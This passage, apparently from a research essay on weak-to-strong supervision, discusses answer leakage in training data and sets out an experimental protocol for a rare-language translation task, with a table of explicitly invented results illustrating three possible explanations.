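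One objection is that unlabelled material can contain the answers implicitly. It did in both of these experiments, because the questions came from the documents or from papers of the same kind. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering work, says the exam questions came from the papers.

Training data can reveal the answers without stating them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) analyses how a model can learn the outcome of a forecasting question that never appears in its training data, because later text reflects what happened. For example, a model could infer that a country had been in recession from an article about its recovery. Similarly, all the text in a rare language comes from people who speak it, so if the test asks which sentences are grammatical, that text is a large collection of correct examples. Burns and colleagues suggested avoiding human-level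 text by collecting responses only from weaker models, but there may be no weaker model that can write in a rare language at all.

As the objection says, the text always carries some implicit information about the answers, since otherwise it could not give the student an advantage. But researchers can exclude text in which someone states the answer or performs the task, so that the student has to work the answer out. One check is to put passages from the material in the supervisor's prompt, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with abstracts, and drop any question the supervisor can then answer from a single passage.

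Researchers could withhold answers more strictly by inventing a domain. For example, they could write thousands of fictional patient records in which one treatment tends to work better than the others, without any record saying so. They could then ask which treatment a new patient should have, which could be answered only from the pattern across the records. It is unclear whether continued pretraining would teach a student this pattern, but researchers could test that before involving a supervisor.

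### A protocol for a rare language

Suppose a team has two million words of letters and radio transcripts, with no translations, in a language that has almost no text online. The team also has a few fluent speakers willing to write questions. Each question pairs a sentence in the language with an English translation, and the model must say whether the translation is correct. Each wrong translation changes one detail, such as who did what to whom. Every English sentence appears once as a right translation and once as a wrong one, so the model can't tell which is correct from the English alone.

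The speakers write 13,000 questions: 1,000 for training the supervisor, 10,000 for training the student and 2,000 for testing, with no sentence shared between the groups. At a minute each, that is about 220 hours of work. The team then takes these steps:

1. **Count documents.** The team picks two models of different sizes from a family with public pretraining data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* suggests searching the data of the open OLMo models for overlap with a test. The team counts documents in the language, documents that pair it with English, and documents that contain any test sentence. The counts are only a rough guide, since *The Future of Facts* notes that it is hard to estimate how common a particular fact is even with full access to the data.
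2. **Score both models before fine-tuning.** They answer the test questions with a few examples in the prompt, and also complete passages in the language. The team records how often the two models give the same wrong answers, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* treats similarity between supervisor and student as a possible predictor of the gain.
3. **Prepare two students from the larger model.** One continues pretraining on the two million words, mixed with English so that it doesn't lose its general ability. The other, a control, continues on the same amount of English alone. The supervisor gets neither.
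4. **Measure the ceiling at three sizes.** The team trains separate copies of each student on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 correct labels. It trains another copy on the supervisor's labels for the same 10,000 questions.
5. **Calculate an interval for PGR.** The team repeatedly draws a random sample of the test questions, with replacement, and recalculates all three scores on each sample. It also repeats the training with several random seeds. If the interval for the gap between supervisor and ceiling includes zero, it reports the raw scores and no PGR.

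The table shows invented results that would point to each of three explanations. PGR uses the ceiling at 10,000 labels. The intervals account only for variation in the choice of test questions and treat the three scores as independent.

| | Latent advantage | Mere teaching | Shared ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, after 1,000 correct labels | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| Student before fine-tuning | 60% | 50% | 50% |
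| Student after 100 correct labels | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| Student after 1,000 correct labels | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| Student after 10,000 correct labels | 81% | 80% | 53% |
| Student after 10,000 weak labels | 72% | 71% | 52% |
| PGR (95% interval) | 0.61 (0.50 to 0.71) | 0.59 (0.48 to 0.70) | None; the gap is 1 point, give or take 3 |

With a latent advantage, the student is far ahead of the supervisor after only 100 correct labels, which are too few to teach it much of a language, and later labels add little. With mere teaching, the student is still behind the supervisor at 100 labels and improves steadily with more. It beats the supervisor by 6 points when both have had 1,000 correct labels, so it is the better learner, but it had no relevant knowledge for weak labels to bring out. With shared ignorance, even 10,000 correct labels make almost no difference.

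The usual ceiling and PGR can't distinguish between the first two explanations, but the control student can help. If the student that read the letters and transcripts got the results in the first column and the control got those in the second, the text added 24 points after 100 labels but only 1 point after 10,000. If both students got the results in the first column, the advantage came from their original pretraining or from general skill, and the document counts would help show whether leakage was a likely source.

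A slow start doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, especially if the student completes passages in the language well. A fast start can also mislead if one common word, such as a negation, is enough to answer many of the questions. The team can check for this by scoring the 100-label student separately on test sentences whose main words never appear in those 100 examples. If it does about as well on these as on the rest, it must have learned those words somewhere else.
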